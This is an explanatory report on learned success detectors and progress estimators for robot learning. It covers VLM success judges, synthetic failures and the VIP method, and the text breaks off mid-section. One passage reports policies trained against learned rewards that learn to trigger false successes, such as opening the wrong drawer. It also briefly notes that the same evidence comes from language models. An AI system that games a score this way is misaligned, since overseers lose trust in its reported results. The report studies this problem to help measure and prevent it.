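# Learned success detectors and progress estimators for selecting robot data and policies

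## What do success detectors and progress estimators do in robot learning?

Success detectors and progress estimators are learned models that evaluate a robot's behaviour from camera images. A success detector predicts whether the robot completed its task. A progress estimator scores each moment of an attempt by how far the task has advanced. If the task is to open a drawer, for example, a half-open drawer should score between a closed one and a fully open one. Robotics researchers use these models to sort training recordings, to label what a robot did on its own, and to compare versions of its control software. Without them, a person has to watch the robot or its video to make these assessments.

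### One drawer, from demonstration to checkpoint

A robot arm in front of a small cabinet might be given the instruction "open the middle drawer". *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) lists this task among the 40 original tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. A person first steers the arm through the task many times, usually by remote control. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains the camera images and the arm's actions. For *RoboCat* (2023), Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues collected 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of each new task.

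Behaviour cloning then trains a policy, the model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, to reproduce the recorded actions. Training treats good and bad recordings alike, so if the operator pulled the wrong drawer in one of twenty demonstrations, that demonstration carries the same weight as the other nineteen.

Once trained, the policy drives the arm by itself, and each recorded attempt is called a rollout. Training also produces checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved at different points in training, and someone has to choose among them. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy's error in reproducing demonstrations held back from training is a poor guide to how well it does on a real robot. So someone has to run each checkpoint on the robot and count how often it opens the drawer.

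Researchers have to judge success in demonstrations, in rollouts, and again when they evaluate checkpoints. Bousmalis and colleagues, for example, trained policies on demonstrations and then used them to collect many more recordings autonomously. Learned classifiers marked which attempts had succeeded, and the team trained the next version of the policy on the enlarged dataset. They still counted successes by hand for the final results.

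### Why nobody can just run a test

A unit test checks a sorting function by comparing its output with the right answer, and a program can check a simulated robot's success in much the same way. LIBERO defines success through predicates, which are statements about objects that are either true or false. One predicate, cited in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), is true when the bowl rests on the plate. Another is true when a drawer is open. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes how the simulator checks the predicates after every control step and ends the episode once they are satisfied. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote a similar rule that requires a simulated middle drawer to open at least 54 millimetres, which the program measures at the drawer's joint.

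A camera does not directly measure how far the drawer is open. The arm may hide the front of the drawer, and a small gap may be hard to see from above. A laboratory could fit a position sensor to the drawer, but the stove and the bowl would need their own sensors. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that direct access to the scene's state is practical mostly in simulation or specially instrumented environments.

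Studies also define "open" differently. In their human-run tests, Zhou and colleagues counted a drawer as open if it was pulled out at least 1.5 centimetres, so a drawer pulled out by 3 centimetres passes their test but fails the one Luo and colleagues used. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) identify both difficulties, reading the state from pixels and deciding which states count as success, in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. The robot might also open the upper drawer when the instruction named a different one. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

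People can handle most of this, but slowly. Zhou and colleagues report that a thorough evaluation of one policy, OpenVLA, took more than 2,500 rollouts and more than 100 hours of human labour, or roughly two and a half minutes per rollout. That time includes resetting the scene and running the robot as well as scoring, so a detector alone would save only part of it. Their system also needed a second learned policy to reset the drawer after each attempt.

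*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and finds a trade-off between availability and credibility. Availability is how easily, how early and how often one can get a verdict. Credibility is how strongly a high score indicates success at the task. A person watching the drawer gives the most direct verdict but takes the most effort. A written rule is easy to apply and repeatable once something supplies the drawer's position. A learned detector can judge many tasks from video with little effort, but its verdicts depend on how well it generalises beyond its training data. The easiest signal to obtain is one the policy already computes, such as the uncertainty in its actions, but this describes the policy more than the drawer, so uncertainty can be low while the arm pulls the wrong handle.

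A simulator can check exactly, and with little effort, whether the final state meets a set of conditions, but it misses anything those conditions leave out, such as a cup that the arm knocked over on the way. Human labels can also be wrong, and Wan and colleagues note that researchers rarely report how often their human judges err.

### From image subtraction to general models

Early systems used hand-written rules to detect success. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), the rule checked whether the gripper had failed to close completely, a sign that it held something, and then compared photographs of the bin before and after the arm tried to drop the object. *QT-Opt* (2018) also relied on comparing photographs, and an inspection of 28 grasps recorded as misses found that 3 had succeeded. *MT-Opt* (2021) replaced the rule with a neural network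 that judged success from the final image of an attempt. The network needed about 5,000 labelled images per task, including near misses such as food lying beside a plate, and people had to keep labelling as the robots reached unfamiliar situations. In 2023, Du and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on text together with images or video that can answer questions about them, to judge whether a robot, a simulated agent or a person had completed a named task. In 2026, *RoboReward* trained general-purpose models on 45,000 scored episodes from many kinds of robot, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* listed 114 methods. Researchers still build detectors for a single scene, partly because they have become easy to make. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to answer "Is the drawer open?" with about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes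 to collect.

### Success, progress, reward and value

These methods return numbers that look alike but mean different things, so Liang and colleagues classify them by what each one estimates. A success detector estimates whether the task is done. Its output can be a yes or no, a probability, or a grade, such as the 1-to-5 scale that Lee and colleagues use. A single score for a whole execution is an endpoint judgment.

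A progress estimator gives a dense judgment, meaning that it scores how far along the execution is at each moment. For the drawer, the score might start at 0, rise when the gripper takes hold of the handle, and reach 1 when the drawer is open. It should fall again if the drawer slides shut. Zhang and colleagues argue that estimating progress is harder than detecting success because progress depends on what happened earlier. If the instruction is to open the drawer and then close it, the first and last images may be almost identical, even though the first should score 0 and the last should score 1.

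Success detectors and progress estimators are both reward models, a term for any learned model whose score of behaviour helps to train, select or evaluate a policy. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write a reward model as a function R(o₁, …, o_T; c) → (r₁, …, r_T), where the o's are the robot's observations, c is the instruction, and each r measures how well the behaviour fits the instruction at that moment. A success detector is the simple case in which only the final score matters.

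A value function is different again. It estimates how much future reward one can expect from a given state:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is an average over what may happen next, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value depends on which policy acts from that state onward. Suppose the drawer is half open, γ is 0.99, and the only reward is 1 for finishing. If a policy finishes nine times in ten, always after 50 more steps, the value is 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54. If another policy always lets the handle slip, the value is 0. A progress estimator should give the same score in both cases, because the drawer is equally far open.

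### Counting a detector's mistakes

A yes-or-no detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a policy attempts the drawer 100 times, and a careful person checks every verdict (the counts are invented):

| | Middle drawer open | Middle drawer not open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | 36 true positives | 12 false positives | 48 |
| Detector rejects | 4 false negatives | 48 true negatives | 52 |
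| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A false positive is a failed execution that the detector labels a success. Wan and colleagues mention a case in which large general-purpose models, used as judges, classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. A false negative is a successful execution that the detector labels a failure, like the three good grasps that *QT-Opt* recorded as misses.

The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the detector accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it accepts, 12 of 60, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted executions that succeeded, 36 of 48, or 75%. Overall accuracy is 84%, but this figure does not separate accepted failures from rejected successes.

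Precision also depends on how often the robot succeeds in the first place. If p is the share of real successes, then

precision = (p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

If a weak policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the same detector accepts 9 of the successes and 18 failures, so its precision drops to 33%.

Most demonstrations, by contrast, succeed. Among 1,000 demonstrations with 50 failures, this detector would remove 40 failures and 95 good recordings. Precision would rise only from 95% to almost 99%. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how much the failures hurt and how much the discarded good recordings would have helped.

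### What a mistake costs in each use

Wan and colleagues order the uses of such a score by whether anything searches for wrongly scored executions. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model needs higher fidelity when its use puts it under more optimisation pressure.

Filtering a fixed collection of recordings puts the least optimization pressure on the detector's score, because the operators made the recordings without reference to the detector. A false positive adds a failure to the policy's training data, and a false negative discards usable data. Wan and colleagues therefore want the two error rates reported separately.

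Detectors are also used to rank policies or checkpoints, where a mistake can lead to releasing the wrong one. The detector in the table would report a 48% success rate for a policy that succeeds 40% of the time. The ranking is still correct if the two error rates are the same for every checkpoint, because a better checkpoint still gets a higher number. But suppose a second checkpoint succeeds only 35% of the time and mostly fails by opening the upper drawer. If the detector accepts half of its failures, the reported rate is 64%, and the worse checkpoint ranks higher. Wan and colleagues say that errors in filtering and ranking average out. That seems right for scattered errors but too optimistic for a detector that repeatedly accepts the same kind of failure.

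The pressure is much stronger when the score serves as a training reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the score, so it can also move the policy towards behaviour that scores well without completing the task. A mistake that the detector rarely made before training may then become common, because the robot learns the behaviour that triggers it. The survey's evidence for this comes mainly from language models, but Luo and colleagues have since observed it on the drawer task, where training against a learned reward made the robot open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often.

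The last use in the survey's order is gating actions at run time. The score determines within milliseconds whether the robot may carry out an action. A mistake can damage the hardware, so errors are clearly more serious here than in the other three uses. It is less clear that this use also involves the strongest search for errors in the score, since a policy that is no longer learning doesn't adapt to exploit them.

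Labelling a robot's own rollouts has no fixed place in this order. In the first round it resembles filtering, because the detector had no influence on the policy that produced the rollouts. Once the policy has trained on the accepted rollouts, its next rollouts reflect the detector's mistakes, and each further round makes the procedure more like training on a reward. From here on, this report focuses on filtering, labelling and ranking, and discusses reward training and run-time gating where they expose errors that matter for those three uses.

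## How does a success detector decide that a task was completed?

A success detector computes a score from images of an attempt, usually along with the instruction. It then accepts or rejects the attempt by comparing the score with a threshold. Early learned detectors each handled one task, often from a single image.

### One classifier per task

In *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (2021), Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kitchen task from only five demonstrations. A person guided the robot's hands through the task and touched a sensor on its head at the end. Images from before the touch counted as non-success and images from after it as success. These labels took almost no effort, but every demonstration ended in success, so the classifier learned to tell an unfinished task from a finished one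 without training on any failed attempts.

For RoboCat, Bousmalis and colleagues also used rollouts from policies, which sometimes fail. Their annotators marked only the moments when a task went from unsolved to solved, or the reverse. Each label applied to every later time step until the next mark. This works because a task that is solved at one time step is almost certainly still solved at the next. If a robot inserts a gear at step 700 and knocks it loose at step 1,000, two marks are enough to label the whole recording. A recording of 1,200 steps typically needed fewer than five marks, and often just one.

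With these labels they trained a ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, for each task. It processed images from three cameras separately, in case the arm blocked one, then averaged the resulting features and classified that moment as solved or unsolved. The detectors were about 90% accurate, which the team considered good enough for sorting training data and for deciding which task the robot could attempt next, but not for reporting results. The 90% figure doesn't show how many of the errors were failures classified as successes. The method also works only if the final state shows whether the task succeeded, so it would not suit an instruction to open a drawer and close it again.

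### Detection as a question

A per-task classifier needs new labels and training for every task. Du and colleagues instead include the task description in the model's input. Their method, SuccessVQA, trains a vision-language model to answer yes or no to whether the robot did what the instruction named. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Flamingo on eight-frame clips that each covered about seven seconds. The correct answer was "yes" if the clip ended with the task solved.

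An attempt usually spans several clips, so the detector also needs a rule for combining the answers. Du and colleagues accepted an attempt at a set of real gear tasks if the first clip was judged unsolved and the last one solved, so that the robot got no credit for a gear that was in place from the start. In a simulated household, where success could depend on behaviour along the way, they accepted an attempt if any clip got a "yes". Under the household rule, each extra clip is another chance for a false positive. A detector that wrongly accepted 5% of clips, with independent errors, would accept about 40% of failed attempts that were ten clips long.

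The team compared Flamingo with a separate ResNet-18 for each of the six gear tasks. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test condition | One ResNet-18 per task | Flamingo, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera | 97–99% | 82–96% |
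| Camera on the other side | 51–86% | 76–91% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 72–94% | 82–96% |

The small classifiers were more accurate in familiar conditions, but some of them were close to chance when the camera moved. The accuracies in the first row are probably too high for both methods, because that test included all the training episodes. Flamingo judged gear removal less accurately than insertion, and the small classifiers still outperformed it on all three removal tasks when there were extra objects in the scene.

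New tasks were much harder than new camera angles. On unseen household tasks, Flamingo reached 59%, and a detector designed for that environment reached 50%. Human raters reached about 88% because they sometimes disagreed with each other. The household detector also received the instruction as text, so language input alone can't explain Flamingo's advantage. Du and colleagues credit its pretraining on large amounts of images and text.

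### From frames to a verdict

Current detectors use larger VLMs and often sample the whole attempt. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a detector with 27 billion parameters that receives ten evenly spaced frames and the last image from any extra cameras. It doesn't write out an answer. The software reads the scores that the model assigns to the words "false" and "true", here z₀ and z₁, and converts them into a probability. Leaving out two negligible correction terms, the formula is:

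P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀) / T))

Chen fitted the temperature T on validation data and set it to 0.9. If "true" scores one point higher than "false", the probability of success is about 75%, so the detector accepts the attempt with a threshold of 0.5 but rejects it with a threshold of 0.8. Changing T makes the probabilities more or less extreme, but it doesn't move any of them across 0.5.

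Raising the threshold reduces false positives but rejects more real successes. A team with plenty of recordings might accept that. But the same threshold can be stricter on one robot than on another. Chen measured the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. It was about 3 percentage points on a type of robot in the fine-tuning data and 15 points in unfamiliar settings, where the model often predicted probabilities that were too low. So it seems worth checking the threshold against some locally labelled attempts before using a detector on a new robot.

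A detector's accuracy also depends on how many frames it sees. Chen found that in unfamiliar settings, RoboJev gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with the full input, but only 78% of the time with the final images alone. The last image can't show whether a drawer was already open at the start, and the arm may be blocking the view. Even ten frames can miss a brief event, such as a spill.

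A general VLM can also judge success from a prompt, without fine-tuning. *OSCAR* (2026), which introduces a model that generates robot videos, uses a VLM to judge whether the robot in each video succeeds. The judge receives 32 frames and returns a yes-or-no verdict, a score from 0 to 100 for partial progress, and a one-sentence reason. In a check on 100 real clips, it accepted 33 of 50 successes and 5 of 50 failures. That is fairly strict, and because a yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to lower, making the judge more lenient would mean changing the prompt or using the progress score instead.

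### Grades from 1 to 5

Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to grade a finished attempt:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

The choice of grades followed a reinforcement learning experiment in simulation, in which policies improved faster when a learned model scored progress than when it gave a yes or no. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to assign consistently. The experiment didn't test whether grades are also better for filtering recordings.

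A filter still needs a cut-off, and grade 4 is hard to classify. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) turned RoboReward's graded clips into a pass-or-fail test, counting 5 as a success and 2 and 3 as failures, and leaving out 4 as ambiguous. Someone filtering demonstrations has to either accept or reject the 4s. Under RoboReward's grading instructions, a robot that puts an object in the right place but doesn't let go can still earn a 4, so a policy trained on clips graded 4 could learn not to let go.

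Most of RoboReward's training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 episodes from each of its datasets and gave them all a grade of 5. They added 7,337 training examples from RoboArena, where people had scored real policy rollouts, including natural failures. Artificial failures that they generated brought the training set to 45,072 examples. They fine-tuned two versions of the VLM Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the grade from the video and the instruction.

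### Making failures out of successes

The artificial failures all start from successful videos. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes the video and plans new instructions that the robot's behaviour would satisfy to different degrees. A language model then writes an instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, and the VLM checks the results. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf gets partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper. An instruction to clean the pot gets a 1. A detector has to compare the video with the instruction to tell these cases apart, because the arm moves equally smoothly in both.

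This training helps a detector recognize wrong-object failures. It helps much less with physical mistakes, because every video still shows a robot acting competently. None of them shows the gripper slipping off the handle or something falling on the floor.

The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. This teaches the detector that moving towards the goal isn't the same as reaching it. But a shortened video often stops while the arm is still working, while a robot that fails may finish its routine and still leave the drawer closed. A detector could learn to look for an interrupted movement and miss the closed drawer. The labels can also be wrong. Chen trained RoboJev with both kinds of artificial failure. He notes that a shortened attempt may still satisfy a shorter instruction, and he gave these examples a fixed weight of 0.5. Lee and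 colleagues had a VLM check each example and discarded those whose grade didn't fit.

Neither method deals well with failures in which the robot performs the right action in the wrong place, such as putting a bowl beside a plate when the instruction was to put it on the plate. Liang and colleagues point out that changing the instruction teaches the detector which task a video shows, whereas in this failure the instruction stays the same and one relationship in the scene changes. This may slightly understate what rewriting can teach, since a video of a bowl on a plate could be paired with an instruction to put the bowl in the sink. But rewriting can only use the places where demonstrators put things, and they rarely put a bowl just beside its plate. To learn that difference, a detector needs hard negatives, which are failed executions that closely resemble successes.

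To measure the effect of the artificial failures, Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without them. The table gives the average error in grades, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena clips only |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten instructions only | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten instructions and shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The artificial failures helped a lot on the whole benchmark but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform, is too narrow to train a general detector. That is plausible, but all the benchmark's other failures came from the same rewriting and cutting procedures, so some of the gain may come from training on the same kind of artificial failure. Navasardyan and colleagues raise this concern about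 constructed failures in general, since a detector can score well by recognising traces of how they were made.

### What the sensors can reveal

A detector can only reject a failure that leaves a trace in its input. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied false successes, which are attempts that pass the robot's own check although the task failed. In simulation, a two-armed robot had to transfer a cube or insert a peg. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction so that a scripted controller sometimes failed. For each task, the study kept 500 attempts that had passed a simple check based on joint data. The simulator's exact state showed that 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed.

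Bedi then trained two small classifiers to find these failures. One received 39 statistics about the speed of the robot's joints. The other received three numbers describing the object's position and visible size in the final camera image.

| Task | Input | False successes caught | Real successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 98% |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% |
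| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% |

Joint data were almost sufficient for detecting success with the cube. With the peg, a detector using joint data missed about a third of the failures and would have discarded about a fifth of the good attempts.

Even these results for joint data are probably too optimistic. The simulator had no sensor noise, and early in the cube task the average joint speeds of successes and failures differed by only about 0.1%. Bedi expects a real robot's sensor noise to hide a difference that small. The scripted controller also used the peg's true position to adjust its path, so a learned policy might produce different joint data. Finding the object with the camera was easy too, because the software could detect it by colour in a clean, rendered image. The study covers only two tasks with one random seed.

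Real camera images are harder to judge. Navasardyan and colleagues found that VLMs did well when an object's movement showed the outcome, but were close to chance when success depended on contact, as in assembling close-fitting parts. In one failed grasp, some grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success". Its written reasoning often mentioned a doubt and then accepted the attempt anyway, though the team read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol. The judge in *OSCAR* tended to err toward reporting failure instead.

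A detector can also misjudge a clearly visible outcome. Lee and colleagues report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed. When prompted to describe the video, the model generated a description in which the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. This description came from a separate prompt, so it doesn't prove how the model arrived at the grade.

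Sometimes the video doesn't show whether the task was completed. One person labelled 200 public robot videos for Chen's evaluation and marked 65 as unclear. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models that score robot behaviour, and none of the interfaces they used could report that the view was insufficient. A detector still scores such a video, and the threshold turns that score into a yes or a no.

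## How does value-implicit pre-training learn progress from video?

A progress estimator needs a target for every moment of an execution, and labelling video frame by frame is slow. Videos of people doing everyday tasks can be used without such labels, because the order of their frames already shows a task advancing. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a model on these videos and then used it to score the movements of robots that were not in its training videos. Their method, VIP, compares an image of the current scene with an image of the goal and treats the distance between them as the work still to do.

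### What the videos leave out

Reinforcement learning normally needs recorded actions and rewards. A video of someone opening a drawer includes neither the person's muscle commands, which a robot arm couldn't use anyway, nor scores for the frames. But people usually act with a purpose, so the last frame of a clip often shows what they were trying to achieve. VIP treats that frame as the goal and the clip as a path towards it.

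Value-implicit pre-training gives each frame a reward of 0 if it is the goal and −1 if it isn't, so no labelling is needed. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with later steps discounted. Ma and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.98. One step before the end, the value is −1. Ten steps before the end, it is −(1 + 0.98 + … + 0.98⁹), or about −9.15. A model that predicts these values estimates how much longer the task will take. This is a rough measure of progress, because a person who opens a drawer slowly seems further from the goal than one who opens it fast, even when both drawers are equally far open.

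Value-implicit pre-training used about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings of daily life. The clips are 10 to 150 frames long and total 4.3 million frames. The training procedure also cuts shorter pieces out of these clips and treats the last frame of each piece as its goal, so one clip can supply many goals, such as a half-open drawer.

### How the actions drop out

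The derivation starts from a problem that looks impossible to solve with video alone, which is to find the best policy for the person in the video:

maximise over π and φ: E[Σ γᵗ r(oₜ; g)] − KL(d_π ‖ d_D)

Here π is the person's policy, oₜ is the frame at time t and g is the goal frame. The encoder φ is a neural network that turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, called its embedding. The sum is the discounted reward the policy can expect. The distribution d_π describes the frames and actions the policy would produce, and d_D describes those in the recordings. The KL divergence measures how far d_π departs from d_D, so subtracting it keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. This is offline reinforcement learning because the policy learns from fixed recordings, and it is goal-conditioned because the reward depends on a chosen goal.

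The recordings have no actions, so Ma and colleagues gave each step a placeholder action to make the formula well defined. They then switched to the dual problem. Many optimisation problems with constraints have a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value, in which the unknowns are prices attached to the constraints. The constraints here are a kind of bookkeeping: the visits to a state must equal the visits that begin there plus the visits that arrive from other states. There is one price per state, and these prices form a value function V. The policy disappears, which leaves:

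max over φ, min over V: E_g[ (1 − γ) E[V(o₀; g)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g))] ]

E_g is an average over goals. Inside it, the first average is over opening frames o₀, and the second is over pairs of successive frames, o and o′. We can remove the last dependence on actions by also assuming that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so that the next frame of the video can stand in for the action's outcome. This assumption isn't quite true, since a cup can slip from someone's hand, but it allows every remaining quantity to come from video.

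The expression inside the exponential is the difference between two estimates of the current frame's value. One is V(o), and the other is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next frame. This difference is called the temporal-difference error, and for a correct value function it is zero at every step along the best path.

### Value as a distance

Here the team took a shortcut. They assumed that the search for the best V had already succeeded, so that only the encoder was left to train, and they wrote that V as a negative distance:

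V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖₂ = −d(o)

This is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The method is called value-implicit because it has no separate value network. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the best value function has this form. For example, a distance is the same in both directions, so mending a cup counts as no harder than breaking it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit but didn't find that it hurt their results.

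Substituting the distance gives the final loss:

L(φ) = E_g[ (1 − γ) E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(γd(o′) − d(o) − δ(o))] ]

Here δ(o) is the reward defined earlier, 0 for the goal and −1 for any other frame, so −δ(o) usually adds 1. The paper's displayed formula has the opposite signs on the two distances inside the exponential, which is almost certainly a misprint. The signs above follow from the paper's derivation and match both its pseudocode and the loss as restated in *LIV*, a follow-up paper by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023).

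The first part of the loss pulls the opening frame towards the goal. By itself, it would teach the encoder to give every image the same embedding, which the second part counteracts. For a frame ten steps before the end, the ideal distance to the goal is 9.15, and for the next frame it is 8.31. The exponent is 1 + 0.98 × 8.31 − 9.15, which is about 0, so the exponential is about 1. If the encoder leaves the next frame at 9.15, the exponential rises to about 2.3. If it places the next frame at 12, the exponential is about 37. The second part therefore penalises a big jump away from the goal much more than a small one, which favours distances that shrink in small, steady steps.

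### Contrastive learning across time

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give related items similar embeddings and unrelated items dissimilar ones. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) used unlabelled videos filmed from several viewpoints to train an encoder that placed frames of the same moment from different cameras close together and frames from different moments far apart, even if they looked alike. A robot could then imitate a person by keeping the embeddings of its own video close to those of the person's video.

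With a single camera, training moves the embeddings of frames close together in time toward each other and those of frames further apart in time away from each other. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) uses this version along with two other training signals, one that links each video to a written description and one that keeps the embeddings compact. R3M became VIP's closest comparison because both use the same encoder architecture and Ego4D clips.

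Ma and colleagues show that their loss can be rearranged into a contrastive one with unusual roles. The first part pulls the opening frame toward the goal frame, although the two are the furthest apart in time. The second part uses the frames in between as negatives. It doesn't push them away from the goal directly, but it stops the distance between consecutive frames from shrinking by holding them to the one-step rule. If each frame is a step further from the goal than the next, the early frames end up far away. Each training batch also includes pairs of frames from other videos as extra negatives.

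The team also proved that if the best value function is an embedding distance, the distance to the goal falls at every step of an optimal path. People in videos take only roughly optimal paths, so the proof gives reason to expect smooth distances but doesn't guarantee them.

In a small test, the team trained VIP and the single-camera time-contrastive method on 100 demonstrations of a simulated sliding door, with embeddings of two numbers that they could plot. The time-contrastive distances had many local minima, points where any small change increases the measured distance to the goal, while VIP's distances declined smoothly. A robot that tries to reduce this distance can get stuck in a local minimum, so smoothness matters more for a reward than for an image encoder.

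### Turning distance into a reward

To score a robot, someone supplies a goal image, such as the last frame of a demonstration. The encoder stays frozen, and the reward for a step is the drop in distance:

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁; g) = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁)

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer. It first catches only the edge of the handle, so it has to let go and try again. The distances are invented:

| Frame | Scene | Distance to goal | Reward for the step to this frame |
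|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper above the cabinet | 8.0 | – |
| 2 | Gripper on the edge of the handle | 5.0 | +3.0 |
| 3 | Gripper lets go and backs away | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | Gripper firmly on the handle | 4.0 | +2.5 |
| 5 | Drawer open | 0.5 | +3.5 |

The step to frame 3 gets a negative reward, even though the robot couldn't have opened the drawer without it. A correct value function would give this step a positive reward, because frame 3 is two steps from the end and frame 2 is three steps away. The learned distance wrongly puts frame 2 closer to the goal because it looks more like the goal image, which shows the gripper at the handle. Liang and colleagues describe retreating for a new grip as a typical case in which embedding distances indicate a setback.

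A rise in distance can also be justified. When Ma, Liang and colleagues scored a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the distance rose in the middle, where the robot lifted the hat higher than necessary. The same negative reward can therefore come from a wasted movement or a necessary detour.

Negative rewards are also common in ordinary recordings. Ma and colleagues collected real-robot recordings, mostly of successful demonstrations, in which the VIP distance rose at about 24% of steps. The distance rose at 32% of steps for R3M and 44% for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. These counts don't separate detours from small fluctuations, but treating every negative VIP reward as a mistake would flag about a quarter of a typical recording.

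The rewards always add up to the first distance minus the last, which is 7.5 in the table, because each intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once. The total reward is therefore an endpoint judgment, and it can't distinguish a smooth execution from a clumsy one if both start and end at the same distances. The individual rewards provide the dense judgment, since they measure progress at each step.

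The distances also have no fixed scale. Dividing by the first distance gives a rough percentage of progress, 1 − d(oₜ)/d(o₁), which for the five frames is 0%, 38%, 19%, 50% and 94%. The last frame is below 100% because the scene doesn't match the goal image exactly. In another kitchen, a fully open drawer might reach only 80%, so a success threshold chosen for one setup may fail in another.

### Planning in a simulated kitchen

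The first experiments used FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. Ma and colleagues combined 12 tasks with three camera positions and specified each task with a goal image. In the easy setting, the arm started near the object and had 50 steps. In the hard setting, it started above the stove and had 100 steps.

The first experiment used the distance as the score for a planner. At every step, the planner tried 32 sequences of 12 actions in the simulator and scored each by how close its final image was to the goal. With VIP, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks. In the hard setting, it made little progress with any of the other frozen models, which included R3M, CLIP and two encoders trained on ordinary photographs.

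When the team let the planner try more sequences, VIP's success rate rose to 44%, while the rates for R3M and a standard image encoder often fell. A stronger search was better at finding images that scored well under those models without bringing the task closer to completion. This is the optimisation pressure that Wan and colleagues describe, applied here to a frozen score. VIP's distance remained useful under the amounts of search that the team tried, though on 4 of the 12 tasks its rewards did not correlate strongly with hand-written ones from any camera position.

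VIP also supplied both the image features and the reward for policies trained by reinforcement learning. These policies reached about 40% success across the two settings, counting the best result so far at each evaluation. With the same features but a reward only for finishing the task, the policies solved no tasks. The dense reward mattered because a robot that never finishes the task by chance never receives a reward for finishing.

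One comparison tested whether VIP's advantage came from being a better image encoder. When each model only supplied features for behaviour cloning in simulation, R3M reached 55.9% and VIP 53.6%. R3M was therefore at least as good an encoder, though it was much worse as a reward. This isn't surprising, since Nair and colleagues built R3M as a frozen visual encoder for imitation. With it, a real arm could learn household tasks such as folding a towel from 20 demonstrations per task. A model's performance as an encoder is therefore a poor guide to whether its distances measure progress.

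The second comparison removed the first part of the loss, which pulls the opening frame and the goal together. It used a value function trained on the same videos with only a one-step rule. This function did better than the earlier models in the easy setting but far worse than VIP in the hard one, where the robot starts further from the goal. So the first part of the loss seems to help over longer distances.

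### Weighting demonstrations on a real robot

The real-robot experiment is closer to this report's subject because the score determined how much each recorded step counted in training. The four tabletop tasks were closing a drawer, pushing a bottle, placing a toy watermelon on a plate and folding a towel. Each task had 20 demonstrations except closing the drawer, for which the team combined 10 demonstrations with 20 failed attempts to make learning harder.

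Instead of weighting every recorded step equally, as behaviour cloning does, the team used reward-weighted regression. It multiplies each step's weight by exp(τR), where R is the VIP reward and τ controls how strongly rewards matter. Training then minimises:

L(π) = −E[exp(τR) log π(a | φ(o))]

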